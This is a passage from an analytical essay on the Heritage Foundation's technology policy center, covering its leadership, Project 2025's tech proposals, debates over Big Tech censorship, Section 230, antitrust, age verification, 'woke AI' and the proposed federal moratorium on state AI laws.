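# The Heritage Foundation's technology policy center and its positions on AI

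## The center, its people and Project 2025

The Heritage Foundation is a conservative think tank in Washington, D.C. Edwin Feulner and Paul Weyrich founded it in 1973, and it became well known in 1980 with *Mandate for Leadership*, a book of policy proposals for the incoming Reagan administration. Its technology policy unit opened in May 2020 as the Center for Technology Policy and is now the Center for Technology and the Human Person. The center's staff write about social media, children's safety online, competition with China and, increasingly, artificial intelligence.

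Much of that work concerns when conservatives should use government power over technology companies, a question that divides the American right. Heritage's stated principles include free enterprise and limited government, which would suggest using that power rarely, but several of the center's writers have supported using it often, at least with Big Tech (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft). The position has shifted as the people in charge have changed.

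### From national security to the human person

The Heritage Foundation (2020) placed the new center inside its Davis Institute for National Security and Foreign Policy, under Klon Kitchen, a former national security adviser to Senator Ben Sasse. Kitchen had argued that the Chinese telecom company Huawei was an extension of the Chinese government. The center's first agenda reflected similar concerns, covering global competition in technology, homeland security, the data that companies and governments collect on Americans, and AI. Kay C. James, then Heritage's president, promised work on the guardrails needed to ensure that people use AI ethically.

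Kitchen left after nine months. His successor, Lora Ries, came from homeland security and immigration policy, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Lora Ries to Lead Heritage's Center for Technology Policy* (2021). She was appointed in February 2021, weeks after Facebook and Twitter suspended Donald Trump's accounts, and James now cited "Big Tech censorship" alongside China as a reason for having the center.

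That April the Heritage Foundation (2021) announced two research fellows. Dustin Carmack had been chief of staff to the director of national intelligence. Kara Frederick had spent six years as a counterterrorism analyst at the Defense Department, with three deployments to Afghanistan, and then led counterterrorism programs at Facebook. She became the center's best-known voice, mostly through a February 2022 report on how to hold Big Tech accountable.

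Sources conflict on when Frederick became director. Her government financial disclosure, which ProPublica published as *Kara Frederick*, lists her as director from May 2021 to January 2025. But in March 2022, the Heritage Foundation's *National Security Institute Selects Heritage's Kara Frederick as Visiting Fellow* still called her a research fellow. The most likely explanation is that the disclosure gives her last title for her whole time at Heritage, since it also dates one of her Heritage retirement plans from May 2021. If so, she became director in spring 2022 or later.

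Frederick left for the White House in January 2025, and Wesley Hodges became acting director. The center changed its name in the early summer of 2025, while he held the post. The Daily Signal's author page, *Wesley Hodges*, lists him at the Tech Policy Center, and the Heritage Foundation's staff page, also titled *Wesley Hodges*, lists him at the Center for Technology and the Human Person. Daniel Cochrane, a researcher at the center, used the old name when he signed a letter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on May 21. The new name appeared on July 1 in the Heritage Foundation's *Former DOJ Official Theodore Wold Joins Heritage as Visiting Fellow* (2025), which did not explain the change.

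The new name expresses a point of view, unlike the generic old one. The reason for the change has to be inferred, but a manifesto Heritage backed in January 2025 offers a good clue. Published as the Institute for Family Studies' *A Future for the Family* (2025), it opens by warning that new technology "threatens to supplant the human person". Emma Waters of Heritage co-wrote it with four others and was an analyst in the center later that year. Heritage as a whole was also reorganizing its work around four themes, with the family listed first.

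Bret Swanson has been the center's director since June 1, 2026. He ran a technology research firm and spent ten years at the American Enterprise Institute, another conservative think tank, where he co-founded the technology program (Heritage Foundation, 2026). Dean Ball joined Heritage as a visiting fellow three months before Swanson's appointment (Heritage Foundation, 2026). Ball had been a senior adviser on AI in the White House science office, where he worked on the administration's AI Action Plan.

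They work under Kevin Roberts, Heritage's president since 2021. In late 2025 Roberts defended the broadcaster Tucker Carlson for interviewing Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist, and then apologized. Sixteen of the people who left Heritage went to one rival, former Vice President Mike Pence's group Advancing American Freedom, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative think tanks jostle for influence months after Heritage Foundation exodus*. Roberts was still president when NPR interviewed him in November 2026 for *President of The Heritage Foundation looks ahead to the future* (Larson, Schmitz and Robbins, 2026).

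### Who speaks for Heritage

Heritage's research papers carry a notice that nothing in them necessarily reflects the foundation's views. The notice appears on *Age Verification* (Tutor 2025), which argues for age checks on pornography and social media sites. It also appears on *Technology and the Human Person* (Swanson and Richards 2026), even though that paper sets out an agenda for the whole center and Jay Richards is a Heritage vice president. Cochrane's letter to the FTC and Frederick's 2021 testimony to Congress carried similar notices.

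Notices like these are common at think tanks and are not evidence that Heritage disagrees with its own papers. But they make a signed article weaker evidence of Heritage's position than a press release quoting Roberts or the annual report that he and the chairman introduce. A visiting fellow's views are weaker evidence still. Theodore Wold, for example, was senior counselor at the software company Palantir when he joined the center to advise on issues including enforcement against Big Tech.

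In 2025 Heritage Action, the foundation's lobbying sister organization, endorsed the budget bill known as the One Big Beautiful Bill while it still contained the moratorium, which would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Dupré, in *The Architects of Project 2025 Are Suddenly Very Concerned About AI Safety*, took this as a sign that Heritage's worries about chatbots were hollow. But endorsing a huge tax and spending bill is poor evidence of anyone's view of one clause in it. The center's staff spent weeks briefing congressional offices on the moratorium's trade-offs, and the Heritage Foundation's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) counts its removal from the bill as a success.

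### The camps on the right

Conservatives who argue about technology fall roughly into three camps. Free-market libertarians distrust government power over companies even when they dislike what the companies do. When the FTC asked in 2025 whether platforms were censoring users, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on Technology Platform Censorship* warned that the agency was entering "a constitutional minefield", because the First Amendment protects a platform's editorial choices. The tech right consists of investors, founders and officials who support Trump and want few limits on AI development. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's AI and cryptocurrency czar, was its most powerful member in government. The pro-family right puts protecting children, families and workers ahead of the industry's freedom to build, and *A Future for the Family* is its manifesto.

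For a few months in 2025 the second and third of these looked like partners. That February, Katherine Boyle of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave a talk on a "tech–family alliance", in which technology would make working from home easier and education cheaper. Ehrett (2026), in *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, argues that the alliance is dead and was bound to fail because the two sides have rival ideas of what a human being is. In his account, the industry got the policies it wanted while social conservatives had little influence.

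Roberts has put Heritage closest to the pro-family camp. In the press release on the manifesto, the Heritage Foundation (2025) quoted him as wanting entrepreneurs and regulators to put the family above "bureaucratic, corporate, and even military interests". The 2026 appointments complicate the picture, since Ball came from Trump's White House and Swanson from a think tank with a free-market reputation. In *Technology and the Human Person*, Swanson and Richards say that threats to children worry them most, but they also tell policymakers to resist the urge to "act first and ask questions later". They ask whether conservatives can avoid both cheerleading for the industry and "screeds against 'Big Tech'". The second phrase seems to be a comment on some of the center's earlier work.

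### What *Mandate for Leadership* asks for

Project 2025 was Heritage's plan for the next conservative presidency, and the 2023 edition of *Mandate for Leadership* is its policy book. The book goes through the federal government agency by agency, with a different author for each chapter, so its technology proposals are scattered.

The harshest of these proposals are in Roberts's foreword, where he calls for outlawing pornography and shutting down technology companies that help to spread it. Brendan Carr, already a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), wrote the chapter on that agency. He asks it to issue an order narrowing Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. He also wants rules that make platforms explain how they moderate content, payments from Big Tech into the federal fund that subsidizes phone and internet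 service, and a ban on TikTok. Adam Candeub, a law professor, wrote the chapter on the FTC. He suggests, among other things, that the agency treat contracts platforms make with children without a parent's consent as a possible unfair or deceptive practice. Carmack's chapter on the intelligence agencies is mostly about who controls them and how to keep them out of domestic politics.

The Project 2025 book has no chapter on AI. Dupré writes that Project 2025 calls for widespread deregulation of the AI industry, but the book's remarks on AI are brief and mostly concern China or the government's own use of the technology. This is largely because the book came out only about five months after ChatGPT. Heritage's views on state AI laws and children's chatbots are found in what the center's staff wrote later.

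### The authors and alumni in government

During the 2024 campaign, Project 2025 became a liability for Trump, who said he knew nothing about it. But he later made Russell Vought, who had written the book's chapter on the president's executive office, director of the Office of Management and Budget. In October 2025, Trump posted that he was meeting Vought, "he of Project 2025 fame", to decide which agencies to cut.

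Several of the technology people also went into government. Trump made Carr chairman of the FCC in January 2025, and Candeub, who had written about the FTC, became the FCC's general counsel. Frederick's disclosure lists her new job as senior policy adviser to the White House deputy chief of staff and shows that the Trump-Vance transition had paid her $7,000. On February 10, 2025, Jake Denton announced that he was the FTC's new chief technology officer. He had graduated from college in 2021, according to *FTC hires Heritage Foundation policy alum as tech chief* (2025), a Reuters story in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald. ProPublica's *Jake J. Denton* gives his job at Heritage as research associate.

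Denton had written that Big Tech used weak antitrust enforcement to "kill competition" and "cozy up to hostile foreign actors". He arrived at the commission with a group of like-minded hires, and a source there told Axios' *Scoop* (2025) that Big Tech was now "on notice". Still, his role as chief technology officer is advisory, and the commissioners decide which companies to sue.

Heritage says nearly 200 of its former staff and trainees are in the administration, though most presumably don't work on technology. The people with the most influence over AI policy in 2025 were from the tech right. Sacks led the policy until early 2026 with Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, and then moved to a presidential advisory council. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Krishnan was about to leave too, and that Ryan Baasch of the National Economic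 Council was continuing their approach. None of the three came from the center.

### What the administration did with the proposals

Trump's actions match the book most closely on presidential power, a subject only indirectly related to technology. In his part of the book, Vought calls for more presidential control over the executive branch, and Trump issued an executive order asserting control over independent agencies, including the FTC and the FCC. By May 2025 only Republicans sat on the FTC. These changes may matter more to technology companies than anything in the chapters on Big Tech, because the agencies that regulate them now answer more directly to the president.

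Trump also brought back Schedule F, a job category that makes it easier to fire civil servants who work on policy. Heritage lists this among the *Mandate* recommendations he carried out, but Trump had created Schedule F himself by executive order in October 2020, when Vought was running the same budget office.

On content moderation, the match is partial. Carr wanted the FCC to write transparency rules, but the FTC acted first, opening an inquiry in February 2025 into platforms that "deny or degrade" service because of users' views. Axios (2025) described the agency as looking to redefine what counts as deceptive or anticompetitive conduct. In a letter filed as Heritage Foundation (2025), Cochrane urged the FTC to go further and declare shadowbanning (making a user's posts less visible without telling the user) an unfair and deceptive practice. Heritage's people and the FTC's Republicans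 wanted similar things, but the inquiry was a request for comments and did not itself create a rule.

Heritage's call for antitrust enforcement against Big Tech, which was still among its priorities for 2026, has had a mixed reception from the Trump administration. The FTC continued its cases against Amazon and Meta, but it had filed the Meta case in Trump's first term and the Amazon case under President Biden, so neither resulted from Project 2025. Axios' *Project 2025 architects lay out 2026 policy vision* noted that Trump has overseen a string of technology mergers and encouraged AI with minimal regulation.

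On TikTok, Trump did the opposite of what Carr had asked for by repeatedly delaying enforcement of a 2024 law that required the app to be sold or banned.

NPR's *A rift in MAGA has top Heritage Foundation officials leaving* (2025) fairly credits the administration with carrying out "many" of Project 2025's plans. But the administration's actions could match those plans without having been influenced by them. A book that covers every major agency will include many things that any Republican president would do. Carr and Candeub held their views before Heritage asked them for a chapter, and Trump could have appointed both even if the book had never existed. Heritage also has a reason to claim credit in its annual report, which is addressed to donors.

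Trump may also influence Heritage, and they may agree on some policies because Heritage has adopted his positions. The Washington Examiner describes Roberts as wanting to "institutionalize Trumpism", and The Dispatch has called Heritage "effectively a reactionary arm of Trump's operations".

Better evidence of influence would be an official who changed course after hearing from Heritage, or a rule that contained wording from one of its papers. The public record has little evidence of either on technology. It does show access. JD Vance, while still a senator, told NOTUS that Roberts was "somebody I rely on a lot". If Heritage has influenced the administration on technology, it more likely did so through private advice of that kind than through a book chapter, and private advice is much harder for outsiders to check.

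## Big Tech, free speech and children online

Kara Frederick's *Combating Big Tech’s Totalitarianism* (2022), written nearly three years before she went to the White House, is the center's fullest argument for using government power against Big Tech. She described a threat so serious that it "requires drastic action". Roberts went further in the press release, *Heritage Calls for Sweeping Reforms to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (Heritage Foundation, 2022), calling Big Tech "the enemy of the people".

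Frederick's best example is Parler, a social network popular with conservatives. After the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, Google and Apple removed Parler from their app stores and Amazon stopped hosting it, all within about 48 hours. Parler was the most downloaded app in Apple's store at the time. The app store removals only made it harder to get, but it went offline when Amazon stopped hosting it. Frederick concludes that censorship is most dangerous at the lower layers of the internet, such as cloud hosting, where a few executives can shut down a company.

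Frederick also argues that the companies increasingly act with the government. In July 2021 President Biden's press secretary, Jen Psaki, said the White House was "flagging problematic posts for Facebook". Within a month, Facebook removed 12 people whom the White House had blamed for most of the anti-vaccine misinformation on the platform. Frederick writes that a company that removes speech because officials want it gone is in effect the government's agent, so it makes little sense to treat the removal as a private choice.

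She thinks private power can threaten liberty even when no government official is involved. Mailchimp, GoDaddy and GoFundMe had dropped conservative customers or campaigns, and people depend on services like these for much of daily life. She admits that her approach has drawbacks and risks, and asks lawmakers to confine it to technology companies.

The libertarian Cato Institute replied that refusing to publish people doesn't violate their rights, because they can still speak elsewhere. In its example, a church that ejects atheists for handing out copies of *The God Delusion* during Mass hasn't taken away their freedom of speech. Cato also noted that two smaller video sites had offered to host Joe Rogan's podcast while the White House was criticizing Spotify over it. But Rogan had a huge audience to offer a new host, while Parler needed a server. Parler found one after about five weeks but,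 by Frederick's account, never won back even 4 percent of the users it had gained just before the shutdown.

### Did platforms discriminate against conservatives?

One of Frederick's main statistics is that Twitter suspended 21 conservatives for every liberal. The figure comes from *It Isn't Your Imagination* (2019), a Quillette article by Richard Hanania, then a research fellow at Columbia University. Hanania listed prominent people and groups whose suspensions had made the news. Of the 22 that had stated a preference in the 2016 election, 21 had supported Trump. The only Clinton supporter was the actress Rose McGowan, who had posted someone's phone number.

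Frederick disclosed in an endnote that the "liberals" were one person. Roberts (2022), in *It's Time To Win the War Against Big Tech*, did not disclose this when he wrote that platforms had suspended Trump supporters "21 times as often as Clinton supporters". A list of 22 names can't support that claim about rates without figures for how many prominent supporters of each candidate used Twitter.

Cato looked up the 21 that Heritage counted as conservatives. They included David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader, the white supremacist Richard Spencer, the American Nazi Party and Tila Tequila, whom Cato calls an anti-Semite. Techdirt's *Does Twitter Have An Anti-Conservative Bias, Or Just An Anti-Nazi Bias?* (2019) had raised much the same objection three years before Heritage used the figure. Counting these four is embarrassing for a conservative think tank, but the ratio without them is still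 17 to 1.

More importantly, Trump supporters may have broken the rules more often. Hanania calculated that they would have to do so at least four times as often for such a lopsided result to have even a 5 percent chance of occurring. His arithmetic is right. If Trump supporters commit four out of five violations, the chance that they receive at least 21 of 22 suspensions is 4.8 percent. He said a fourfold difference "doesn't seem credible".

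Later research makes it more credible. Mosleh (2024), in *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, summarized a study of 9,000 Twitter accounts, half of which had used a Trump hashtag in October 2020 and half a Biden one. By the following July, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group. But the Trump group had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites. The researchers had politically balanced groups of ordinary people rate the sites, as well as fact-checkers. The pattern held even when only Republicans did the rating, according to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*

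The study shows that a neutral policy against misinformation would also have produced a large gap, so the gap alone is weak evidence of discrimination. But Mosleh acknowledges that the study can't rule out bias. Sharing a bad link is not necessarily a violation, and the period included Twitter's purge of more than 70,000 accounts linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found a similar pattern without relying on fact-checkers. They studied Community Notes, the system in which users of X (formerly Twitter) write corrections to posts. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Between January 2023 and June 2024, Republicans' posts received 2.3 times as many published notes as Democrats' posts, even though Democrats posted more.

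Some conservatives suspect that platforms hide their posts without removing them. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) tracked 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts every hour and found no evidence that TikTok was suppressing either side to a moderate or large degree. The study could have missed smaller effects, and its findings about TikTok in 2026 may not apply to Twitter or Facebook in 2020.

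A Wall Street Journal report that Frederick cites is better evidence than the 21-to-1 figure. It describes two tools that Facebook built after the 2016 election. Facebook's researchers estimated that without the tools, Breitbart would get 20 percent more traffic and The Washington Times 18 percent more. These are large effects on particular publishers, but they don't show whether Facebook was targeting the publishers' politics or their reliability. Twitter and Facebook also restricted a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop weeks before the 2020 election. Twitter's chief executive and its head of trust and safety later called the company's decision a mistake, according to ProMarket's *Whats in the Twitter Files* (2023).

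### Section 230 and the right to sue

Section 230 shields websites from liability for users' posts and also protects sites that remove material in good faith. Frederick would withdraw protection when a company removes, labels or promotes speech because of its viewpoint, and she counts "misinformation" rules as viewpoint discrimination.

Under Frederick's plan, a platform that deleted a post questioning a vaccine could no longer use Section 230 to get the user's lawsuit dismissed. The user would still need grounds to sue, because losing immunity would not make the deletion illegal. Frederick would therefore let users sue for fraud or breach of contract when a company enforces its policies inconsistently. Executives of companies that claim to be neutral would have to sign a personal statement saying so, and could be personally liable if it were false.

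Free-market conservatives should find contract enforcement the easiest part of her plan to accept. But a company can easily avoid it by no longer claiming to be neutral and reserving the right to remove whatever it likes. That might make companies more honest, but it wouldn't restore the posts they removed.

Frederick's proposal to change Section 230 drew sharper objections. In *The Heritage Foundation Wants To Break the Internet*, a reply in the libertarian magazine Reason, Lancaster (2022) agreed that some of the incidents Frederick described were troubling but called viewpoint neutrality unworkable, since people disagree about what is neutral. The change would apply to every website, so a church that deleted atheists' comments from its site could lose protection. Frederick would let a site limit itself to one subject if it stayed neutral within that subject, but this wouldn't help the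 church, because an atheist's comment on a sermon is on topic.

Cato warned that sites would have to accept pornography, beheading videos and spam or give up their immunity. This objection is overstated, because Frederick allows for exceptions and deleting spam has nothing to do with viewpoint. Holocaust denial is a harder case for her, because it is legal in the United States and clearly expresses a viewpoint.

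Frederick's critics are right about the history of Section 230. She says the law "enshrined" the claim of Facebook and Google to be neutral conduits, but Congress passed it in 1996, before either company existed. The lawmakers who wrote it said in 2020 that they had meant "to protect and encourage content moderation", as Cato points out. Cato adds that a fact-check label is the platform's own speech, which Section 230 has never protected.

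The Supreme Court has since made Frederick's plan harder to defend. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority wrote that platforms engage in expression when they choose and arrange posts for a feed, and that a state can't override those choices to create a better ideological balance. The Court sent the cases over the Texas and Florida laws back to lower courts. It did not consider whether Congress could offer immunity in exchange for neutrality, which is closer to what she wants.

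### From free-market antitrust to Frederick's plan

Heritage had long opposed tougher antitrust enforcement against technology companies. *Antitrust and the Winner-Take-All Economy* (Abbott 2018) said existing doctrine could deal with any abuses by the new giants. *A Conservative Guide to the Antitrust and Big Tech Debate* (Bakst and Beaumont-Smith 2020) sympathized with complaints about censorship but called antitrust "the wrong tool". Six months before Frederick's report, *Five Conservative Principles to Apply Against Weaponized Antitrust* (Bakst and Beaumont-Smith 2021) compared using antitrust on speech to squeezing a square peg into a round hole. Bakst and Beaumont-Smith preferred reforming Section 230, so Frederick's break with them was over antitrust.

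Under current law, the government has to define a market, show that a company has lasting power over it, and prove that the company gained or kept that power through conduct that harms competition and consumers. Courts usually look for a market share of around 70 percent, so the outcome depends heavily on how the market is defined. Bakst and Beaumont-Smith put Amazon's share at 39 percent of American e-commerce but only 4 percent of all retail.

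Frederick wants Congress to write the consumer welfare standard into law and make clear that it covers free services. She also wants enforcers to argue that losing access to political speech is itself a harm to consumers. She would bar the largest platforms from favoring their own products or running both the buying and selling sides of the advertising market.

The National Taxpayers Union's *Empowering Government to Fix Big Tech* objects that antitrust law already covers harm to quality and innovation, so free services aren't exempt. The group argues that nobody can measure harm to free speech, so officials would have to make political judgments, and it thinks it "wildly optimistic" to expect those judgments to favor conservatives. This is a strong objection, since Democrats will run the agencies again at some point. Cato complains that Frederick never defines the markets the companies have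 allegedly monopolized. It also notes that her proposed ban on self-preferencing resembles Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar's bill and could stop Apple from selling iPhones with its own apps installed.

Court rulings since then have partly vindicated both Frederick and her former colleagues. Federal judges ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and in 2025 that it had done so in advertising technology, where it ran tools for both publishers and advertisers, an arrangement Frederick had singled out. But the government won under existing law, as Bakst and Beaumont-Smith said it could, and neither ruling depended on political speech. In November 2025 another judge ruled for Meta, finding that it did not currently have a monopoly in a market that included TikTok and YouTube.

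Parler would be a difficult case even under Frederick's approach. She wants a flat ban on companies colluding to deny people internet services. Apple, Google and Amazon acted within 48 hours of each other, but they were all reacting to the same riot, so the timing doesn't prove they colluded.

### Government pressure on platforms

Cato found Psaki's remarks less alarming than Frederick did because the White House could only ask Facebook to remove posts. That is formally true, but a request means more when it comes from a government that can also sue or regulate the company. Frederick's proposal is closer to libertarian principles on this point. She would bar officials from pressing platforms to remove lawful speech and take away the legal immunity of officials who did so.

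In April 2022 the Department of Homeland Security created a Disinformation Governance Board led by the researcher Nina Jankowicz. The Heritage Foundation's *Biden Takes Deserved Heat for “Disinformation” Board and Its Politically Charged Director* (2022), by a researcher in its border security center, called the board "the last source we should consult for trusted information". The homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, said it was an internal working group that would not monitor Americans. But Grassley and Hawley (2022), two Republican senators, wrote that whistleblower documents showed a larger role. The department paused the board within weeks and closed it that August, and the Heritage Foundation credited public pressure. Because the board barely operated, it is better evidence of officials' intentions than of actual censorship.

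Heritage welcomed Elon Musk's agreement to buy Twitter that same April. In the foundation's *Heritage President Reacts to Elon Musk’s Twitter Takeover* (2022), Frederick, by then the center's director, asked Musk to restore Trump's account and publish Twitter's algorithms. She added that Americans "shouldn't have to rely on billionaires" to protect free speech. Her point has held up well. A 2026 experiment that Nature Asia summarized found that X's algorithm showed users more conservative posts and fewer from traditional news outlets. Conservatives may prefer that to the old Twitter, but a private owner still decides what the platform promotes.

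Musk then gave journalists internal records that became known as the Twitter Files. In *Big Tech, Big Government Jackboots Trample Free Speech Rights*, published in the Daily Signal, then Heritage's news site, Stepman (2023) interpreted them as evidence that the government had worked with technology companies to manipulate opinion and silence critics. The files document frequent contact between officials and Twitter, but the journalist Matt Taibbi wrote in the first installment that he had seen no evidence of government involvement in the laptop story.

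Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users accused Biden officials of coercing platforms into removing posts about Covid and elections. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the plaintiffs had no standing to seek an order against the officials. They hadn't shown that particular officials had caused particular platforms to restrict their posts, or that this was likely to happen again. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating posts and had started doing so before many of the officials' contacts with them.

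The Court did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment. A month earlier, in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, it had unanimously confirmed that officials may not coerce companies into suppressing speech. The principle is settled, but violations are hard to prove. Frederick's plan would help somewhat by making it easier to seek damages for past removals, which doesn't require showing that more are coming, but users would still have to trace a removal to an official.

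Her rule would also restrain Republicans. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, and Attorney General Pam Bondi said the Justice Department had demanded the removal.

### Children and age checks

Frederick's case on children relies heavily on Facebook's internal research, in which 32 percent of teenage girls reported that Instagram deepened their unhappiness at times when they already disliked their bodies. Answers like these are a reason for concern, but they can't establish how much harm Instagram causes. In 2022 she wanted companies to enforce their own age limits and improve parental controls, and thought Congress should require the controls if companies had made no significant commitments after three years. By 2025 the center was asking for more, and Tutor's paper argued for age checks on pornography and social media sites.

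Civil-liberties groups object that a site can't identify children without checking adults too. Adults may have to show identification or submit to a face scan to read lawful material, and the records can leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said hackers might have obtained identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted for age-related appeals. Frederick made a similar argument in her own report, where she opposed Apple's 2021 plan to scan devices for images of child abuse because she expected companies and governments to turn child-safety tools against conservatives. Age checks are less intrusive than scanning someone's phone, but they can link people's identities to what they read.

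In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a Texas law requiring age checks on commercial sites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The dissenters wanted strict scrutiny, the much harder test that the Court had applied to a similar federal law in 2004.

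*Paxton* does not settle the question for social media, where most posts are legal for minors to see. In August 2025 the Court let Mississippi enforce a law requiring age checks and parental consent on social media while a challenge continued. But Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

Some states have put the duty on app stores instead. The store checks a user's age once, links a child's account to a parent's, and asks the parent to approve each download. Fewer companies handle identity documents this way, and parents can refuse downloads in one place. But the Texas version covers nearly all apps, including those for news and books. A federal judge blocked it in December 2025, comparing it to making every bookstore check customers' ages at the door.

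The Kids Online Safety Act would instead regulate how platforms are designed. The Senate version would require them to take reasonable care that features such as endless scrolling don't contribute to harms like eating disorders and depression. Critics fear that platforms would remove lawful material as a precaution, especially on gender and sexuality. Heritage strengthened that argument in 2023 by posting that "keeping trans content away from children is protecting kids". The Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House didn't vote on it. Senators reintroduced it in May 2025, and that December a House subcommittee advanced a version without the duty of care.

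### A federal privacy law

A general privacy law would protect children without requiring anyone to prove their age. Frederick proposed one that would require companies to get users' explicit permission before sharing their data with third parties, with possible exceptions for law enforcement and national security. It would also strictly limit how long companies could keep biometric data, such as face scans. People could sue violators for a minimum sum plus legal fees, even if they couldn't prove a larger loss. Many Republicans dislike this right to sue because they expect a flood of lawsuits. It was one reason House Republican leaders opposed a bipartisan privacy bill in June 2024, and a committee canceled its vote on the bill minutes before it was due to start.

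## Who should make the rules for AI

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the most ambitious federal attempt to govern AI up to that time. It required companies training the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government and told agencies to guard against discrimination by AI systems. Heritage's writers disliked both parts. In *Trump’s Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*, Heritage lawyers Jipping and Malcolm (2025) took the order's goal of "advancing equity and civil rights" as a sign that Biden wanted AI to serve an ideological agenda. Swanson and Richards claim that worries about safety nearly brought AI to a halt under Biden. That is hard to believe, since OpenAI released GPT-4 and several rivals released competing models during those years, and the order didn't require anyone to get a license.

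The center did want some safeguards. Weeks before Biden's order, Frederick and Denton (2023), in *The U.S., Not China, Should Take the Lead on AI*, urged American companies to release parts of their models openly so that outsiders could find malicious uses. They also asked Congress to promote explainable AI, meaning methods that show how a model arrived at its output. The Heritage Foundation's *Jake Denton* page lists his March 2024 article "Big Tech's A.I. Power Grab". The foundation's *California's Gift to Big Tech* makes the related argument that established companies use regulation against open-source challengers.

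### Woke AI

The best-known example of what conservatives call woke AI came in February 2024, when Google's Gemini drew racially diverse Nazi soldiers. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, points out that people noticed only because the pictures contradicted basic history, and a slanted answer about policy is harder to catch.

Trump revoked Biden's order in his first week back in office. In July 2025 he signed another order, telling agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, with exceptions for national security systems, according to ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025). The same day, he released the AI Action Plan, his administration's AI strategy. Hodges praised the plan in a statement from the Heritage Foundation (2025), partly for its position that American AI must be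 free of ideological bias. But the order on woke AI seems to have come from other conservatives. City Journal published an account by a writer who had worked with Sacks and other officials to define the problem of woke AI.

The weakness of the White House's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) is that someone in government has to decide what counts as neutral. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, noted that the order doesn't define "bias", which gives this administration and later ones wide leeway. The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as one of the most destructive ideologies, so its neutrality requirement is already aimed at particular views. A Democratic president could keep the wording and aim it at different ones. But companies can refuse a federal contract, which makes the order milder than a direct rule about what models may output.

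Decent evidence suggests that the models did lean left. *Human Flourishing in the Age of AI* (Thayer, 2026), a paper for the America First Policy Institute, cites David Rozado's study of 24 chat models, which found that almost all of the popular ones gave left-of-center answers on political tests. Thayer adds that the slant appeared during fine-tuning, when developers use human feedback to shape a model's answers, and concludes that it was no accident. Rozado was more careful, calling the comparison with models that had not yet been fine-tuned inconclusive because those models often answered incoherently. His study also dates from 2024, and companies have since replaced all the models he tested.

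The institute's other figures are weaker. It reports that right-leaning outlets make up less than 1 percent of the news sources AI models cite, but this means little without data on how much of the available news those outlets produce. Thayer also describes a Google model that invented criminal allegations against Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican. That was a serious failure, but models invent things about people of all parties.

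### The moratorium

The moratorium divided conservatives because it would have stopped states from regulating AI without creating federal rules to replace theirs. Cochrane (2025) made the center's case against it that June in *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers*. The House bill also covered "automated decision systems", defined broadly enough to include software that makes recommendations to influence people's decisions, which might include TikTok's feed. At least 12 states had passed laws requiring age checks or parental consent for minors on social media, and Cochrane warned that the moratorium could block them. It might also have blocked parts of state privacy laws that limit the use of algorithms to predict people's behavior.

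This reading of the bill was plausible but not certain. A state could have replied that its law regulated who may open an account and did not affect the recommendations. But technology companies were already suing to block many of these laws, and they would probably have made the argument.

Supporters of the moratorium worried that states would create 50 different sets of rules. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets*, written later in 2025, makes their case most fully. By one count, lawmakers had introduced almost 1,200 AI bills. Large companies can afford to comply with many different laws, but start-ups may not be able to. Few companies will build a separate product for each state, so the strictest big state, usually California, can end up setting the rules for everyone. R Street credits the success of the American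 internet to the light national policy that Congress and the Clinton administration chose in the 1990s.

The patchwork of state laws is a problem, though counting bills exaggerates it because most never become law. The problem also supports a national standard better than it supports ten years without one.

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Hodges and Cochrane (2025), in *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy*, took the result as proof that the pro-family right could block the tech right. Blackburn's role gives that reading some support. She abandoned a compromise that would have shortened the moratorium to five years, and according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025), she wanted federal protections for children and privacy first. But 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general also opposed the moratorium, as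 did the Democrats. The margin also overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after the compromise collapsed.

Democrats used Cochrane's article to argue against the moratorium. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes a passage from it alongside statements from the Brennan Center and civil rights groups, and attributes the passage to Heritage as a whole.

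The same article does recommend narrow federal limits on state laws like those of California and Colorado, which Cochrane says impose "doomer" standards and hurt small companies and open-source developers. Colorado's law requires risk assessments when AI helps decide who gets a job, a home or medical care. Cochrane's distinction between state laws suits conservatives, since the laws it would preserve are mostly from Republican states and the two it would block are from Democratic ones. Congress would need a more neutral test, such as letting states regulate how people use AI but not how companies build it.

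### AI charters

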